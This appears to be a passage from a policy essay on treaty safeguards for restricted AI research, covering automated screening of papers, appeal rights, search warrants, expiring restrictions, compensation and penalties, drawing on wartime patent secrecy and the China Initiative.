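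**Automated review** could protect privacy, because people would see only what the software flagged as a violation. But whoever controls the software decides what it flags, and a government could quietly add other subjects. An independent body would need to approve every change and keep a record that courts could examine.

If the same kind of software screened 20,000 conference papers and wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would hold up 400 lawful papers. Their authors would need to know why, but detailed reasons could help a covert project avoid the screen. Officials could give the full reasons to the author and a judge, and publish only a summary.

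Inventors could not **appeal** orders under the wartime patent system, and the orders had no end date. Congress added a right of appeal and a one-year limit in 1951. For searches, Scher suggests requiring warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. This would make it harder for foreign inspectors to harass a laboratory, but a hostile government could refuse every judge likely to approve a search. Warrants would also do little to protect researchers from their own government unless they could appeal to someone outside the country.

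Expiry dates work when officials take them seriously. Gross quotes a wartime official who described a "natural tendency" to play safe and leave secrecy orders in place. Lifting a single order required four agencies to agree and could take six months. The general order of 1945 instead gave agencies 90 days to name the inventions they still wanted secret, and freed the rest. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year. The one-year limit in the 1951 law has had much less effect, because agencies can keep renewing their orders.

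The vetoes in the MIRI agreement would put the burden on those who want a restriction lifted. If each restriction instead lapsed after a few years unless the United States and China both renewed it, outdated rules would expire on their own. But either government could then end an important restriction by refusing to renew it. A reasonable compromise would let restrictions on particular methods lapse this way, but not the limits on large training runs.

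Compensation should reach people who can't easily change fields. Wartime inventors could ask for payment if the government used their invention, but only once they had a patent, and many had no government customer. Firms without a government customer were among those most likely to leave their field. Elite stem-cell laboratories found new funding, while others recovered less well. An AI fund that paid only famous researchers to avoid banned research would miss doctoral students, small companies and universities with few other sources of income.

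The China Initiative shows how frightening paperwork such as Scher's advance registration could become if a mistake might lead to prosecution. The treaty could also reserve criminal penalties for deliberate violations and let people correct honest errors without punishment, which would have very little downside. Some guilty researchers would falsely claim to have made a mistake, but far more innocent ones would have a reason to keep working and to tell inspectors the truth.
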